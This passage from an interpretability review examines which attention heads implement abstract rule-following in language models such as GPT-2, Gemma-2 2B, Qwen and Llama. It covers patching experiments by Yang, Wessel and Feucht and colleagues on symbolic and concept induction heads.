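Gemma-2 2B has about 2.61 billion parameters, somewhat more than its name suggests, and the *Gemma 2* report calls it "Gemma 2.6B" in one comparison. The report lists 590,118,912 parameters in the embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, and 2,024,517,888 in the rest of the model, which includes the attention heads. The embedding table is unusually large because the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, intended to cover many languages.

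The next smaller model Yang and colleagues tested is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Gemma-2 2B is from a different, much newer family, and Google trained it partly to imitate a larger model. The sweep therefore can't separate the effect of size from the other differences between GPT-2 and Gemma-2, including their training data.

The number of heads is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and GPT-2 Medium has 384, while Gemma-2 2B has 208. GPT-2 XL also has more layers than Gemma-2 2B (48 compared with 26).

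The smallest Qwen2.5 model in the sweep has 7 billion parameters and the smallest Llama has 8 billion. Gemma-2 2B is the only model tested below 7 billion outside the GPT-2 family, and the only evidence in the sweep that a model of its size can have the full circuit. Smaller Qwen2.5 models exist, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. If Yang and colleagues had included them, they could have looked for the heads within one family down to a third of GPT-2 XL's size. Gemma-2 2B is already the smallest released model in its family.

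Wessel's paper, from 2026, appears to be the only published study that has reused the test, and its smallest model is again Gemma-2 2B. Its one new model, Qwen 3-4B, partly fills the space between 2.6 and 7 billion. As of December 2026, there seem to be no published results from this test for any of the following:

- Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 models from 0.5B to 1.7B
- Llama-3.2 1B
- Gemma-3 270M or 1B
- any model in the Pythia, OLMo or SmolLM families

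Nobody has reported trying a smaller model, and hardware is unlikely to be the reason. Wessel ran the Gemma-2 2B experiments on a MacBook Pro with 36 gigabytes of memory, and a model a quarter of that size would be easier to run. A smaller model might get too few prompts right for the test to work well.

Gemma-2 2B is the smallest model reported to have all three symbolic heads, and the smallest outside the GPT-2 family in which anyone has looked for them. Its 2.6 billion parameters are an upper limit on the size the circuit requires.

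### Related tests on smaller models

Researchers have looked for related heads in models below 2 billion parameters, using tasks that demand less abstraction. Wang tested three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits labelled "A" or "B" according to a hidden rule, such as whether the two digits add up to more than 7, and the model must label a fifth pair. Because the answers are the letters themselves, rather than roles that different words can fill, a head could help by pushing the model towards "A" without representing anything like "the first item again".

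All three models had some heads that supported the correct label and others that worked against it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, disabling either group noticeably changed the model's preference, but disabling both had almost no net effect. Accuracy on that task was 54.6%, and it rose to 61.4% when Wang disabled the opposing heads. A small model can evidently contain heads that respond to the rule and still perform little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues' test doesn't count heads with negative scores, so it wouldn't reveal this conflict.

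*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to the identity rule task, since it also has random tokens. Saanum and colleagues tested several models, including Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B. The sequences repeat a small set of tokens in several fixed orders, so a token's successor depends on which order is in use. The models learned to predict these sequences, and some of their induction heads learned to attend to the successor from the right order. When the induction heads were disabled, the performance of the two smaller Qwen2.5 models fell to chance.

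However, every token in these sequences has appeared before, in the same order. A head can find the right successor by matching several preceding tokens instead of one, which is still exact matching. In the identity rule task, each example has new tokens, so this method fails.

Al-Saeedi and Harma (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, use the term "abstraction head" for a mechanism in small models, which can make their result look more relevant than it is. They report that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template, but they trained their models on sequences built from such templates. The result suggests that a very small transformer can learn this kind of pattern when its training consists of it, but it provides little evidence about whether a model of any given size will learn it from ordinary text.

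The smaller Qwen2.5 models would probably be the most informative to test next. The larger Qwen2.5 models all have the three kinds of head, and Saanum and colleagues found that the smaller ones can pick up structure in random tokens. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model had significant abstraction heads, size could no longer explain why GPT-2 XL has so few.

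## GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters

OpenAI's four GPT-2 models are the only ones below 2 billion parameters that anyone has tested for all three kinds of symbolic head. All four have significant symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but they mostly lack symbol abstraction heads, the first stage of the circuit, which should supply the roles. Yang and colleagues call the GPT-2 results "more equivocal" than those for the other three families.

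The paper links the faint first stage to GPT-2's "poor performance" on the identity rules. It plots accuracy for one to ten examples, overall and for each rule, but states no figures for GPT-2. Each point is based on 500 prompts per rule, so the sampling error is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between GPT-2 and the nine models that are nearly perfect with ten examples. Prompt length can't explain the gap either, because ten examples take up about 64 tokens and GPT-2 can read 1,024.

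### Two strong stages and a faint one

The table gives the approximate score of the strongest head of each kind when the prompt contains ten examples. As with the other nine models, the scores are the highest values marked on the colour scales of heat maps. "None" means that no head was significant.

| Model | Heads | Abstraction, average of both rules | Abstraction, ABA | Abstraction, ABB | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
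|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 144 | none | 0.10 | none | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium (335M) | 384 | 0.15 | 0.24 | none | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | 0.04 | 0.10 | none | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | none | 0.10 | none | 4.8 | 2.4 |

One head in GPT-2 XL has a symbolic induction score of 4.8, which means that patching that head alone multiplies the odds of the wrong item against the right one by about 120.

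Logit gaps differ between models, so the safest way to judge abstraction scores is to compare them with the scores of another kind of head in the same model. The strongest abstraction head scores only about 3% as much as the strongest symbolic induction head in GPT-2 Medium, and about 1% as much in GPT-2 Large. The ratio is 19% in Gemma-2 2B and 8% in Gemma-2 27B, which has the lowest ratio of the nine models with the full circuit.

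An insensitive test can't fully explain these results. In GPT-2 Large, a head with a score of only about 0.04 passed, so any stronger abstraction head in that model should have passed too. The strongest abstraction head in Gemma-2 2B scores about 40 times as high. In GPT-2 Small and XL, no heads passed on the average of both rules, and the published charts don't show the threshold for either model.

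Tokenization is also unlikely to explain this pattern. Yang and colleagues sampled the items from each model's own vocabulary, so each item should be a single token. If GPT-2 had split some items into two tokens, the same pattern would have appeared, because patches meant for the last item of an example would have landed in the wrong place while patches at the end of the prompt would still have worked.

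Abstraction, the first stage, does not improve steadily with size. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and eight times as many heads, yet its abstraction results are no better. GPT-2 Medium has the highest abstraction score, but there is only one trained model of each size, and another trained from a different random start might score differently. Symbolic induction scores tend to be higher in the larger models, although GPT-2 Large scores lower than GPT-2 Medium.

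### Strong heads in models that do badly

These models do badly on the task despite having such effective later heads, perhaps partly because the causal mediation score and accuracy measure different things. In "dog cat dog, oil pig oil, sun key ?", the causal mediation score compares only "sun" with "key", while accuracy requires the model to pick "sun" out of its whole vocabulary. A model can prefer "sun" to "key" and still answer "moon". According to Wessel's figures, Gemma-2 2B repeats either of the two items less than a tenth of the time when the prompt contains no examples.

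Yang and colleagues scored only the two candidate words in verbal analogies. Scoring GPT-2 the same way, on the two items alone, would show how often it prefers the wrong item and how often it produces something else.

The choice of prompts could also matter. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues kept only prompts the model had answered correctly. The revised version specifies 100 prompts for each direction of patching. Its description of the patching mentions a filter for correct answers in the letter-string and verbal tasks, but not in the identity rule task. Wessel mentions their 0.9 threshold only in connection with high-accuracy models. They do not state anywhere which filter, if any, they applied to GPT-2, or how many pairs it left.

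A filter that keeps only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly would remove many pairs in a weak model. In the pairs behind the abstraction and symbolic induction scores, one prompt follows ABA and the other ABB. If a hypothetical model got 30% of ABA prompts and 60% of ABB prompts right, and the two results were independent, only 18% of the pairs would remain. Wessel ran into this problem with backward letter strings. With two examples, Gemma-2 2B got 17.6% of them right, and only 4 pairs remained.

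If Yang and colleagues filtered the pairs, they kept only those where GPT-2 followed both rules. GPT-2 must then have some way of identifying the rule, which makes the lack of abstraction heads more puzzling. If they didn't filter, the averages include many pairs where GPT-2 never followed the rule, which would lower its abstraction scores. But this would also lower its symbolic induction scores, which come from the same kind of pair. Whether they filtered therefore doesn't by itself explain why only the abstraction stage is weak.

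### Why abstraction heads appear only for ABA

When Yang and colleagues split the abstraction scores by rule, they found a few weak heads for ABA in every GPT-2 model and none for ABB. Averaging over both rules partly hides this, because a head that scores 0.10 on ABA and 0 on ABB averages 0.05, which was evidently too low to pass in GPT-2 Small and XL.

The ABA scores presumably come from the pairs in which the receiving prompt follows ABA. In those pairs, a patch from an ABB prompt makes GPT-2 slightly more likely to repeat the second item. No single patch in the opposite direction makes it detectably more likely to repeat the first. A head that carried the role should work in both directions, because it would transfer "B" from an ABB prompt and "A" from an ABA prompt.

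One possible reason is that GPT-2 repeats the more recent item unless the examples clearly indicate otherwise. Some other models also favor the more recent item when they have little evidence. Wessel found that Gemma-2 2B, given one example, got 57% of ABB prompts right but only 17% of ABA prompts. In an ABA prompt, a head that detects the match between the third item and the first would counteract this tendency. Patching the head would remove some of the evidence for that match, so the model would shift back towards repeating the second item. Inserting the head's output into an ABB prompt might have no effect if the model also needs other heads to signal the same match.

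This is a guess, but if it is right, the few heads that pass in GPT-2 detect one kind of repetition without representing roles in general, and calling them symbol abstraction heads would overstate what they do.

### Where the later heads could get the rule

In the three-stage circuit, symbolic induction heads read roles that abstraction heads have already computed. The symbolic induction score measures the effect of a head's output at the end of the prompt, regardless of where the head got its information. It therefore doesn't test whether the roles came from abstraction heads, and a high score in GPT-2 is compatible with several other mechanisms.

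A head could get a positive score without using the rule, most simply by copying from a fixed position. Suppose a head always copies the first item of the last example and ignores the earlier examples. If the receiving prompt ends in "sun key ?" and the supplying prompt ends in "key sun ?", the head outputs "sun" for the receiving prompt and "key" for the supplying prompt. Patching it moves the model towards "key", which is the expected direction when the receiving prompt follows ABA.

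However, the test also runs the pair in the other direction, patching into the ABB prompt. The expected answer is again "key", but the patch now brings in "sun", so the head gets a negative score of about the same size, and the two scores cancel in the average. The scores of a head that always copies the second item also cancel, with the signs reversed. A fixed copier should therefore fail the test unless its effect is much stronger in one direction. Yang and colleagues published GPT-2's scores by rule only for abstraction heads. The same split for symbolic induction heads would show whether they are fixed copiers, because a fixed copier would score clearly positive on one rule and clearly negative on the other.

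It seems more likely that these heads do respond to the examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found function vector heads in GPT-2, and a head that outputs a code for the task could pass this test. Such a head could select where to attend by position, as symbolic induction heads mostly do in Llama-3.1 70B, so it wouldn't need roles for this step. This leaves unexplained how the information these heads collect there in GPT-2 comes to differ between ABA and ABB.

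The MLPs might do part of the computation. Attention heads could copy the first two items to the third position, where an MLP could check which one matches the third. The role would then first appear in the MLP's output. Patching just one of those heads would give the MLP contradictory information. In "dog cat dog", replacing the first item with "cat" leaves the third item with no match, and replacing the second with "dog" leaves it with two. Neither patch would turn ABA cleanly into ABB, so the scores would be weak, as they are in GPT-2.

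GPT-2 might also work out the rule at a position that the test for abstraction heads doesn't cover. The test patches only the last item of each example, though the model has also seen the whole example by the line break that follows. Whole-layer patches support the choice of the last item for Llama-3.1 70B, but nobody has published them for GPT-2, so it may not be the right position to patch in that family.

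Another possibility is that many heads each do a small part of the role, and none does enough to pass. This probably happens to some extent in the largest models, but it is a less natural explanation for GPT-2. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads to share the work, fewer than Gemma-2 2B. Qwen2.5 72B has 5,120, and its strongest abstraction head still scores about 0.4. It would also be odd for GPT-2 to spread the first stage so thinly when individual heads in the next stage have such large effects.

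The later stages can work in a prompt that has no examples for the abstraction heads to act on. Wessel took the outputs of Gemma-2 2B's symbolic induction and retrieval heads from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with none. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56%. But the abstraction heads could act in the prompts that supplied those outputs, so the experiment doesn't explain how the model distinguishes ABA from ABB there. GPT-2 must also have some way to distinguish them in a prompt with examples.

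Three more patching experiments would separate these explanations. If many heads share the role, patching all of them together at the last items should change the answer, even when the MLP outputs there keep their original values. If the MLPs compute the role, patching their outputs alone should change it. If neither has much effect but patching at the line breaks does, GPT-2 computes the rule there. GPT-2 is small enough to run all three on a laptop, and Wessel has already patched groups of heads together in larger models.

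### Model size or training data

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may develop symbolic mechanisms only above some scale, possibly of "model or training data size". They don't specify which of the two GPT-2 lacks. At a conference, they said only that GPT-2's abstraction heads "rarely emerged" and that its accuracy was low.

Comparing the four GPT-2 models gives some evidence that size is not the main limit. OpenAI trained them all on the same text, and the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. If size were the main limit, GPT-2 XL should come closest to having the first stage, but it doesn't. A sudden onset above 1.5 billion parameters would fit the results equally well, but it would have to fall in a narrow range, because Gemma-2 2B has the full circuit and is only about 1.7 times as large as GPT-2 XL, or less if embeddings are excluded.

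Yang and colleagues also take GPT-2 as support for a link between the heads and abstract reasoning, since the nine models with all three kinds of head do the task well and the four GPT-2 models, which lack robust abstraction heads, do it badly. I would count those four as closer to one case, because they share their training data and most of their design. Any difference between GPT-2 and newer families could explain both the poor accuracy and the weak abstraction heads.

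## Gemma-2 2B with one example and with ten

In the GPT-2 models, weak abstraction heads come with low accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether a model that fails the task lacks the circuit or has one too weak to produce the answer. In a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, Wessel compared failure and success within a single model by changing only the number of examples in the prompt. Gemma-2 2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. Its parameters are the same each time, so any head it uses with ten examples is also present with one, but how strongly that head acts can change.

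Wessel ran the test on Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen 3-4B, with one, two, four and ten examples. Qwen 3-4B is the smallest Qwen model with reported symbolic heads. With one example, Qwen 3-4B gets 27% of ABA prompts right, not much better than Gemma, while Llama-3.1 8B gets 60%.

### Head scores at low accuracy

The table gives scores for the strongest head of each kind in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over both rules. The labels give the layer and the head, both counted from zero, so L14H0 is the first head in the fifteenth layer.

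| | 1 example | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ABA | 17% | 93% | 99% |
| Symbol abstraction, L6H1 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| Symbolic induction, L14H0 | 1.40 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Retrieval, L18H6 | 0.82 | 3.94 | 6.73 |

With one example, all three heads already have an effect, and patching L14H0 alone multiplies the odds of the wrong item against the right one by about four. Its score of 1.40 is higher than any symbolic induction head's in Llama-3.1 70B with two examples, where that model gets 95% of prompts right.

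Accuracy and head scores also rise at different times. Between four and ten examples, accuracy has little room left to improve, but the score of L14H0 grows by more than half. A head can promote the right token before the model starts to output it, and continue to do so afterwards. Low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2, or any other model, lacks the circuit.

When the prompt goes from one example to ten, the retrieval score grows about eightfold, the symbolic induction score sixfold and the abstraction score fourfold. Some of this growth may reflect a wider logit gap in the whole model, rather than heads that account for a larger share of it. The abstraction scores are especially hard to compare across prompt lengths because the abstraction patch covers the last item of every finished example, which is one position in the shortest prompts and ten in the longest.

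To score the heads at such low accuracy, Wessel had to drop Yang and colleagues' 0.9 probability threshold and keep every pair that the model answered correctly. Wessel used the same filter at every prompt length so that the scores would be comparable.

The looser filter still keeps only pairs in which Gemma gets both prompts right. With one example, Gemma gets 17% of ABA prompts and 57% of ABB prompts right, so about one pair in ten would pass if the two results were independent. The one-example scores for abstraction and symbolic induction therefore describe the heads only on prompts where Gemma followed both rules, not on the 83% of ABA prompts it gets wrong.

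### The same heads at every prompt length

In Gemma, mostly the same heads lead the rankings at every prompt length, as expected if the circuit only grows stronger. Four symbolic induction heads are in the top five of their type with one, two, four and ten examples, as are three abstraction heads and three retrieval heads. Two sets of five heads chosen at random from the model's 208 would share 0.12 heads on average.

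Counting shared heads ignores their order, and it treats a head in sixth place as if it had vanished. Wessel therefore also used rank-biased overlap, a measure that Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed for comparing lists such as the results of two search engines. It compares the first item in each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and at each depth takes the share of items that the lists have in common. It then averages these shares, giving each depth 10% less weight than the one before:

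RBO = 0.1 × (S₁ + 0.9 × S₂ + 0.9² × S₃ + …)

For Gemma's abstraction heads with one example and with ten, the shares at depths one to five (S₁ to S₅) are 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. The same two heads lead both lists, but the head in third place with one example drops to fifth with ten. Over all 208 heads, the overlap is 0.66.

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated lists about 0.1. The top ten places determine about 86% of the result. This weighting suits the comparison because roughly nine-tenths of the heads have scores near zero and their order is mostly noise. The next table gives the overlap between the one-example and ten-example rankings in each model.

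| Model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

All of these are well above chance, but Qwen 3-4B is much less stable than the other two models. Only one of its abstraction heads and one of its symbolic induction heads stay in the top five throughout, while five abstraction heads and four symbolic induction heads stay in the top ten. Wessel concludes that the leading heads mostly swap ranks, with few new ones entering.

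Qwen 3-4B doesn't fit the pattern of steady growth very well either. The score of its strongest symbolic induction head rises from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then falls to 1.67 with ten. Its retrieval heads tend to get stronger, and the score of one, L24H31, triples. But with ten examples, L24H31 is both the strongest retrieval head and the third-strongest symbolic induction head, so the stages are harder to tell apart in this model. The claim that examples amplify a fixed circuit holds better for Gemma and Llama than for Qwen.

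### Moving activations from ten examples to one

The head scores don't show whether Gemma would answer the failed prompts correctly if its symbolic heads acted as they do with ten examples. Wessel tested this by saving the heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt and inserting them into a one-example prompt. The short prompt was the end of the long one, so if the long prompt ended with "dog cat dog, oil pig oil, sun key ?", the short one was "oil pig oil, sun key ?". Wessel inserted the abstraction heads' outputs at the last item of the example and the other heads' outputs at the end of the prompt.

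The table gives the accuracy on 200 ABA prompts with one example. These include the prompts that the models normally get wrong.

| Heads patched | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen 3-4B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 27.0% | 59.5% |
| Symbol abstraction | 19.5% | 57.0% | 82.0% |
| Symbolic induction | 70.5% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Symbolic induction, from a prompt with other tokens | 54.0% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
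| Retrieval | 67.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| All three kinds | 87.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 30.0% | 66.5% |

Patching all three kinds of head raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88% on one rule and from 57% to 93% on the other, ABB. Patching the same number of random heads made Gemma slightly worse on both rules, so inserting activity from a longer prompt isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

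A simpler explanation is that the patch supplies the answer itself. The two prompts end with the same question, so a retrieval head that has found "sun" in the long prompt would bring "sun" into the short one. Wessel argues against this because retrieval heads alone brought Gemma only to 67%, and because a patch that supplied the answer should have raised accuracy to the 99% that Gemma achieves with ten examples.

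This argument isn't very strong, because a patch that carries only the answer could still be too weak to produce it every time. In Qwen and Llama, patching the retrieval heads also worked slightly better than patching the symbolic induction heads. The control with other tokens is more convincing, because the long prompt follows the same rule but shares no tokens with the short one, so "sun" is not available to copy. Patching only the symbolic induction heads from such a prompt still raised Gemma from 17% to 54%.

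The remaining gap between 88% and 99% probably comes from heads that do the same job under both rules, because the search misses them and so the patch leaves them unchanged. Wessel suggests that some of these heads are in early layers.

Patching the abstraction heads alone had almost no effect in Gemma, adding 3 percentage points on ABA (six of 200 prompts) and half a point on ABB. On ABA, the same patch added 30 points in Qwen and more than 22 in Llama. Gemma may gain less because it needs to combine roles from several examples, and a one-example prompt has only one position where an abstraction head can mark a role.

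A separate study of Gemma-2 2B fits this explanation. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through the model in five more natural tasks. They found that it infers the task by first building up information about the individual examples in its lower layers and then combining it. They did not look for symbolic heads, but abstraction heads would belong to the first step and symbolic induction heads to the second.

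The weak result also limits what we can claim about Gemma. It has abstraction heads by the patching test, but their ranking changes more with the number of examples than the rankings of the other two kinds of head. The evidence that they help the model succeed is also weaker than the evidence for the two later stages or for the abstraction heads in the two larger models.

### Prompts with no examples

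Wessel then removed the last example, leaving only "sun key ?". This prompt doesn't indicate a rule, so it has no right answer. "Accuracy" here means how often the model gives the item a chosen rule would require. Without a patch, Gemma repeated "sun" 1% of the time and "key" 8% of the time.

Each such prompt was paired with two ten-example prompts that ended with the same question, one following ABA and the other ABB. Only symbolic induction and retrieval heads could be patched, because a prompt without a finished example has no place to insert an abstraction head's output. Patching 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from the ABA prompt made Gemma answer "sun" 56% of the time. When the patch came from the ABB prompt, it answered "key" 73% of the time. Both patches were applied to the same prompt, so the difference must have come from the patch.

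Retrieval heads alone reached 18% on ABA. Symbolic induction heads alone reached 31%, or 23% when their outputs came from a prompt with other tokens. Random heads had no effect on ABA. In the other two models, using both kinds of head gave 44% on ABA for Qwen and 72% for Llama.

Wessel takes this to mean that the circuit is "latent" and that examples only supply its input. In one sense this has to be true, since a prompt can't add heads to a model. The more informative finding is that the later stages respond correctly to an input that normally appears only after ten examples, even when the rest of the model hasn't processed those examples in the current prompt.

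### Whether the tokens have to match

A head that carries only a role should be as useful to a prompt with different tokens as to one with the same tokens. To measure this, we can divide the gain from patching symbolic induction heads with other tokens by the gain with matching tokens. For Gemma on ABA with one example, the gains are 37.5 and 54 percentage points, so 69% of the effect remains. The table gives this share for both rules, calculated from Wessel's accuracies.

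| Model | ABA, 1 example | ABB, 1 example | ABA, no examples | ABB, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 69% | 78% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 52% | 44% | unclear | 49% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 91% | 109% | 103% |

In the unclear case, even matching tokens raised Qwen's accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points, too small a gain to calculate a meaningful share. Llama's shares above 100% come from differences of a few prompts. With 200 prompts, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the shares are fairly rough.

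In Gemma and Qwen, the heads' outputs apparently combine the rule with something specific to the tokens in the prompt. But about half or more of the effect remains in nearly every case, so these heads do more than copy particular words.

The 8-billion-parameter model does best, but Qwen 3-4B has the lowest shares of the three despite being larger than Gemma-2 2B, so larger models here don't consistently have more abstract heads. With one model from each family, we also can't separate the effect of size from the models' other differences.

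Training is one such difference. Google trained Gemma-2 2B on 2 trillion tokens to match a larger model's predictions, while Llama's training used more than seven times as much text. In a comparison from the *Gemma 2* report, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 60.3 when it learned from text alone.

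Testing the larger Gemma-2 models would not establish a convincing size trend either. The 9B model also learned by imitation, but from 8 trillion tokens, and Google trained the 27B model on 13 trillion tokens without imitation. Establishing a trend would require several models with the same data and training method. The Pythia models come closer to this but have not been tested.

### Adding the rule as a function vector

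Patching replaces each head's output separately. Wessel also tried supplying each rule, ABA and ABB, to Gemma as a single function vector, built from the 29 significant heads using the averaging method of Todd and colleagues. Because every prompt has different random tokens, averaging should remove most of the information about particular tokens and leave the rule the prompts share.

Wessel then added the vector at layer 12, at the end of prompts that had no examples. This layer is early enough for the vector to affect both the symbolic induction heads and the retrieval heads.

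| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same size | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector depends on the retrieval heads under both rules. It also depends to some extent on the symbolic induction heads for ABA, but not for ABB. This difference may be related to Gemma's bias toward the more recent item, which the vector has to counteract only for ABA.

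These results depend on making the vector 25 times as strong as the heads' summed output. At its natural strength, the vector raised ABA accuracy only to 2%. Multiplying it by 10 gave 55%. Multiplying it by 100 gave 22%, presumably because such a large addition disrupts the rest of the computation. Patching the individual heads reached 56% without any multiplier. The experiment is good evidence that the vector's direction encodes the rule and that retrieval heads can use it, but weaker evidence that the model passes the rule along in this form during an ordinary prompt.

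### Letter strings as a partial check

All of these experiments use the identity rules, which have a very simple structure. To see whether the pattern holds beyond these rules, Wessel repeated the head scoring in Gemma on letter-string analogies. With two examples, Gemma got 89% of the forward problems right but only 18% of the backward ones.

In the backward problems, Gemma got the unchanged third letter right every time but the first letter, which has to change, only 24% of the time, so the low figure doesn't mean that it got the whole pattern wrong. Two of the three letters stay the same under either rule, so Wessel's description of letter strings as a task without copying isn't quite right. The retrieval score adds up the effects on all three letters, so much of it may come from ordinary copying.

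The two later-stage heads that lead in both tasks get stronger with more examples in Gemma-2 2B too. Between one example and ten, the score of the symbolic induction head L14H0 rises from 0.81 to 4.11, and that of the retrieval head L18H6 rises from 10.6 to 17.3. The retrieval head's score grows proportionally less, perhaps because Gemma already copies letters well after a single example.

This replication covers only part of the original study. Wessel did not score the heads of Qwen or Llama on letter strings, and did not move activations between prompts of different lengths. The backward problems yielded very few usable pairs in short prompts. With one example, no backward pairs passed the filter for retrieval heads, so the retrieval score for that prompt length comes from the forward problems alone.

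The abstraction heads' scores grow less evenly. L13H0 is among the top three with one, two and ten examples, but its score only rises from 0.35 to 0.78. L8H2 is the strongest abstraction head with ten examples, scoring 2.39. It scores 0.05 with one example, so a search using only one-example prompts would probably have missed it.

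## Concept induction heads in four models of about seven billion parameters

Researchers have looked for symbolic heads in models with as few as 124 million parameters. They have looked for concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, in a much narrower range of models. Feucht and colleagues examined Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and reported concept induction heads in all four. The two smallest are Llama-2-7b, with about 6.7 billion parameters, and Pythia-6.9b, with about 6.9 billion. The evidence is weakest for Pythia-6.9b, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the others.

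### Patching one token early

Both token and concept induction heads can help a model copy "waxwing" (*w*, *ax*, *wing*). To tell them apart, Feucht and colleagues examine each head's effect one token further ahead than usual. A head that copies only the next token should have no effect on the token after that, while a head that copies the whole word should also make the word's later tokens more likely.

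The test uses two prompts, shown here with ordinary words in place of random tokens.

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | stone if blue w ax wing | stone if blue w |
| Corrupted | nine or cup tall was gas | stone if blue w |

In the clean prompt, a head at the second "blue" can look back and find that "waxwing" came next. In the corrupted prompt there is no "waxwing" to find. The researchers save one head's output at the second "blue" in the clean prompt and insert it at the same place in the corrupted one. The model then reads *w*, and they check whether *ax* has become more probable. They do this for every head, using 1,024 names such as "Paul Chambers", and average the change:

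concept copying score = average of [P′(c₂) − P(c₂)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the name, P is its probability in the corrupted prompt, and P′ is its probability after the patch.

The token copying score comes from the same procedure with two changes. Random tokens take the place of the names, and the measurement is made at "blue" itself, on the very next token (r₁):

token copying score = average of [P′(r₁) − P(r₁)]

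Neither score uses the first token of a real name, because both kinds of head would make it more probable.

The concept copying score depends on more than the patched head. The patch changes the model's activations at "blue", but the model predicts *ax* one position later, at *w*. The patch can affect that prediction only if a head in a later layer attends from *w* back to "blue" and copies the information to *w*. A model with a concept induction head but no such later head would score about zero.

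Some heads might copy several tokens at a time, whether or not the tokens form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effect for random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the scores are differences in probability. Suppose a head raises a token's logit by 1, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If the token's probability was 0.1%, it rises to 0.27%, and the score is 0.0017. If it was 0.001%, the same logit increase gives a score a hundred times smaller. The second token of a real name is usually a more likely continuation than a random token, so names would get higher scores even if the head raised both logits equally. The case for concept induction heads therefore depends mostly on where the heads attend and what happens when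 they are disabled.

### Where the heads attend

If these heads copy whole words, they should attend to a word's last token. Feucht and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends from "blue" to the last token of the word that comes next, and compared this with the head's concept copying score. They weighted attention by the size of the vector the head takes from each position, since a head with nothing to copy often attends to an unimportant token, such as the start-of-text token.

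In Llama-2-7b, attention to the last token correlated with concept copying at 0.44, and attention to the next token correlated with token copying at 0.63. Both correlations were significant in all four models. Most concept induction heads are in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

Some heads do both token and concept induction. The third-strongest token induction head in Llama-2-7b also attends to the end of the word, and some concept induction heads attend to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether token or word. Across all heads, though, token-copying and concept-copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models, so heads that are strong in one role are not generally strong in the other.

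### Disabling each kind of head

The ablation experiments use numbered lists. The model reads ten French words, then the English translations of the first nine in the same order, and has to supply the tenth. In other versions, it has to give synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words, or exactly copy English words or nonsense made from random tokens. Each task has 1,024 prompts. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right. The researchers left out translation pairs that begin with the same token, so copying the French word could not produce a correct answer.

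They disabled the highest-scoring heads of one kind, a few more at a time, by setting their outputs to an average over ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the results separated clearly:

| Task | Concept induction heads disabled | Token induction heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense | Little change | Accuracy falls |
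| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, since each ablation harms a task that the other leaves intact.

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but capitalising words in Llama-3-8b seems to use both kinds of head. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept induction heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense, which suggests that the two kinds overlap more in that model.

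When the French words were single tokens, disabling concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b did less damage to translation, and the contrast with exact copying was weaker. Token induction heads may help with translation when a word is a single token.

The researchers also disabled 32 token induction heads and asked the models to copy whole sentences. Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase, replacing "in many cases" with "many times" and changing the word order. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact, equivalent form. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

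### Changing the word but not the language

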